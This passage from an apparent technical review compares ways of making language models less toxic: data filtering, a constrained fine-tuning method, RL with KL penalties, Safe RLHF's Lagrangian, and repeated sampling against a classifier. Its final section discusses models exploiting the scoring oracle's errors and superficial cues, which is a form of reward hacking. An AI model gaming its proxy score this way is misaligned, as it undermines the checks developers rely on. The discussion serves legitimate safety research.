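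Filtering lost the least utility of all the methods, for both models and on both kinds of test, but it also barely reduced toxicity. The paper's results therefore support the claim that filtering is ineffective much more strongly than the claim that it degrades performance. The paper's defenders could reply that filtering loses a lot of utility for the little toxicity it removes, since Llama lost 0.45 points on MMLU for each point of toxicity removed, compared with 0.14 for the adaptive method. But a developer who cares mostly about utility would choose filtering from this table.

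The filter may not have caused even the small loss. The baseline seems to be the original model, because its toxicity is the same 23.0 percent as in the first test. If so, the comparison combines the effect of fine-tuning on a narrow new mixture of text with the effect of removing the toxic part. Testing a model fine-tuned on the complete mixture would have separated the two. That model might also have been more toxic than the original, in which case the filter reduced toxicity by more than the table shows. Meng and colleagues don't report how much text the filter removed.

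One result does support the claim that filtering degrades the model. When Meng and colleagues had a larger model, OPT-30B, compare continuations of ToxiGen prompts, it chose the filtered Llama's text over the original's 44.3 percent of the time, and the adaptive model's text 51.4 percent of the time. OPT-30B is a weak judge by current standards, and this comparison lacks the same control.

The adaptive method's lead over reinforcement learning is also less certain than it looks. For Llama, the differences are 1.0 point of toxicity, 0.3 on MMLU and 0.4 on reasoning, and the table has no margins of error. The toxicity gap is clearer for Falcon, at 7.3 against 9.8 percent, but Falcon's MMLU scores are too close to the 25 percent expected from guessing to mean much. The reinforcement learning baseline apparently had no penalty for departing from the original model, whereas the adaptive method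 had one on half its data. Without that penalty, the constrained Llama did worse than reinforcement learning on both utility measures. Adding the same penalty to reinforcement learning might have eliminated the adaptive method's lead.

### Classifying insults without writing them

Meng and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-7B to classify comments from Jigsaw's toxicity dataset. Each training example contained a comment and its label. The table gives the average Perspective score of the text each model writes and the area under the ROC curve for classification. This area is the chance that the model ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one.

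| Training | Toxicity of output | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.315 | 0.910 |
| Ordinary, on comments and labels | 0.344 | 0.966 |
| Same, with the constraint | 0.288 | 0.959 |
| Ordinary, on labels only | 0.314 | 0.972 |

Ordinary training on the comments made the model better at recognizing toxicity but also more likely to produce it. With the constraint, the model kept nearly all of the improvement in recognition and became less toxic than it was before training. A filter could not have done this, because it would have removed the toxic comments needed to train the classifier.

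But the last row shows that a much simpler method, training on the labels alone with the loss on the comments masked, gave the best classification score and left the toxicity of the output unchanged. The constraint is worth its extra complexity only if the developer also wants the model to become less toxic than before, or needs it to learn from the text of the flagged examples.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

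Reinforcement learning can use the oracle directly, by rewarding the model when a response passes. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why the reward alone is not enough. The best possible model under that objective would put all its probability on the texts with the highest reward and could end up repeating a single sentence. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for departing from the original model:

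$$J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_0)$$

The best model under this objective gives each text a probability proportional to $p_0\, e^{r/\beta}$, the same expression from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO. If $p^*$ is that distribution and $Z$ is the constant that makes it add up to one, substituting for $r$ gives

$$J = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p^*)$$

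as *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also shows in a short proof. Since $Z$ does not depend on the model being trained, maximizing the reward minus the penalty is the same as moving the model toward $p^*$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the penalty and Meng and colleagues' constraint both lead to targets that multiply the odds of passing and preserve the relative probabilities among passing texts and among failing texts. They differ in how much they raise the odds for each prompt. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the penalty multiplies the odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4, for every prompt. A pass rate of 99 percent on a friendly prompt rises to 99.9 percent, while a pass rate of 40 percent on a hostile prompt rises to only 83 percent. A constraint with $\delta$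 at 0.95 would leave the friendly prompt's rate unchanged and raise the hostile prompt's to 95 percent, which is closer to what a developer worried about abusive customers would want. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) similarly notes that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty trades reward against distance from the original model and does not explicitly aim to satisfy a constraint.

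The difference disappears when every output must pass the oracle. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) proves that as $\beta$ approaches zero, $p^*$ becomes the original model's distribution with every failing text removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. That is also Meng and colleagues' target for $\delta = 1$. A developer can pursue the same target more simply by sampling from the original model, filtering out the texts that fail, and fine-tuning on the rest.

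This makes the weak filtering result for Llama harder to explain. The toxicity-related data in that experiment seems to have been the model's own continuations, so with enough training the filtered model's toxicity should have fallen well below 21.9 percent. Perhaps the training was too light. Imitation raises only the probability of the token that occurred in each sample, while the KL penalty, which had a weight of 10, compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens at every position.

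Methods with the same target can still produce different models if they can't reach it exactly. Reinforcement learning minimizes the divergence of the model from the target, which heavily penalizes failing texts but allows the model to leave out many good ones. Imitating filtered samples minimizes the divergence of the target from the model, which penalizes leaving out good texts but allows some bad ones. Kruszewski and colleagues tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 mathematical problems whose proofs a computer can check. The model trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, did much better than the original model on the first attempt, but the original did better when each had 16 attempts. On one problem, all 16 of the GRPO model's proofs were identical.

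A method between the two extremes, set closer to imitation, solved the most problems in 256 attempts and was still considerably better than the original model on the first attempt. Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the choice of divergence causes the loss of variety, and that the filtered target preserves it. They also warn that weaker adherence to the verifier would matter more for harmful behaviour than for failed proofs. Meng and colleagues' penalty measures divergence in the same direction as reinforcement learning, so it might reduce variety too, but they didn't measure that. Low perplexity does not rule out a loss of variety, since *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) found that some models detoxified with reinforcement learning had lower perplexity than the original GPT-2 but wrote text with extremely little variety.

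### Letting training set the weight

A developer who uses a penalty has to choose its weight by trial and error. *Safe RLHF* (2023) adjusts the weight automatically. It uses one model to score helpfulness as a reward $r$ and another to score harmfulness as a cost $c$. The developer sets a limit $d$ on the average cost, and training looks for a solution to

$$\max_\theta \min_{\lambda \geq 0}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - d\right)$$

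This is a Lagrangian, the standard way to turn a constrained problem into an unconstrained one, and $\lambda$ is its multiplier. Training alternates between updating the model and updating $\lambda$. Suppose the cost is 1 for a rude reply and 0 otherwise, and the limit is 0.05. If 12 percent of replies are rude, $\lambda$ rises and the next updates penalize rudeness more. If the rate falls to 2 percent, $\lambda$ shrinks and the updates give more weight to helpfulness again. Safe RLHF combines this constraint with a KL penalty. In Meng and colleagues' method, by contrast, $\lambda$ stays fixed while the target changes.

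Because the model and the multiplier react to each other, they can keep overshooting. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) reduces these oscillations with updates based on a prediction of the next change. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the guarantees hold only for an average over the models produced during training, and that nobody can deploy this average. It replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the model violates the limit.

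Averaging over prompts can also hide failures concentrated on one kind of prompt. In the customer-service example, 9 of 1,000 replies were rude, so the model would satisfy a limit of 1 percent even though it insulted nine out of ten abusive customers. Meng and colleagues' paper avoids this by applying the required pass rate to each prompt separately, but Meng's dissertation, which presents the same method, averages over prompts. The two versions are equivalent when $\delta$ is 1, the only value used in the experiments, but a developer who wanted to allow a few failures would have to choose between them.

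### Later work

No one seems to have tested the 2024 method independently or applied it to a current model, but many of its parts have reappeared elsewhere. *DiNADO* (2023) had already corrected flaws in NADO's design and combined it with LoRA. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) estimates the chance of passing with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler sequence model for which such chances can be calculated exactly. Methods of this type satisfied logical constraints, such as including certain words, 100 percent of the time, while earlier methods did so between 47.0 and 98.8 percent of the time. This guarantee doesn't extend to toxicity, which has no exact logical definition.

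*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) uses nearly the same formula to improve reasoning. It multiplies a solution's probability by a verifier's estimate that the solution is correct, raised to a power that sets the strength of the guidance. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies a Lagrangian constraint to a model without retraining it. The method calculates the multiplier from a small set of examples and uses it to rank candidate responses. It solves the constrained problem when ranking whole responses, but only approximately when guiding single tokens.

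Recent work that changes the model itself mostly uses reinforcement learning. *Ontology-Driven Control of Conversational Agents with a Use-Case for Job Interview Practice* (2026) trains a model to follow codes for a speaker's language proficiency and emotions. Supervised fine-tuning often made the model forget other abilities, and the model followed several codes at once more reliably when trained with reinforcement learning. *Aligning to constraints for data-efficient language model customization* uses automatic checkers to rank several responses to each prompt and trains on the rankings. Meng and colleagues had dismissed training on pairs of responses, arguing that a toxicity score works much better as a direct reward, but they didn't report a comparison with DPO.

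If a developer needs every output to pass, training alone won't be enough. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) first trains a model toward the filtered distribution, then runs the oracle on each response, discarding failures and trying again. At the toxicity rates in Meng and colleagues' first test, the original Llama would need an average of 1.30 attempts per response and the constrained model 1.12. Training saves little sampling at those rates, but it would save much more on a hostile prompt that the original model answers acceptably only one time in ten.

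### Dependence on the oracle

Every method in this family trains the model to match the oracle's judgments, including the mistaken ones. Meng and colleagues warn that a poor oracle may rely on superficial cues and that the model will learn them. They saw signs of this in the translation experiment, where NADO tended to fix words like "hmm" and "gonna" that lowered the formality score. A translation without such words may score as formal even if the rest of it is casual.

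False positives steer the model away from harmless text, as they do in unlikelihood training. For RealToxicityPrompts, Meng and colleagues treated any text with a Perspective score above 0.1 as toxic. Welbl and colleagues' filter removed 43 percent of C4 at the same threshold, so probably much of what the oracle flagged was harmless.

A KL penalty limits how far training on a flawed score can move the model, but it doesn't correct the score. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments in which an explicit penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the original model, but didn't improve the true quality that the proxy was meant to measure. Stopping training early worked about as well. Human judgment is also an uncertain standard. Korbak, Perez and Buckley cite two well-known projects in which pairs of annotators agreed on the better response only 68 and 72 percent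 of the time.

Meng and colleagues also used the same classifier for training and testing in their main comparison. The filtering baseline used it only to select data, while the other methods optimized the model's output against it directly, which gave them more opportunity to exploit its errors. Scores from a second classifier or human readers would have made the comparison fairer.

Methods like this also need the oracle for longer, because a filter scores each document once, while a constraint needs fresh labels whenever the model changes. Meng used Perspective to label 4 million sentences to train NADO for OPT-30B. Nobody will be able to repeat that experiment once Perspective closes, but the ToxiGen classifier was released with its dataset, so other researchers can still check the main comparison between filtering and the constraint.
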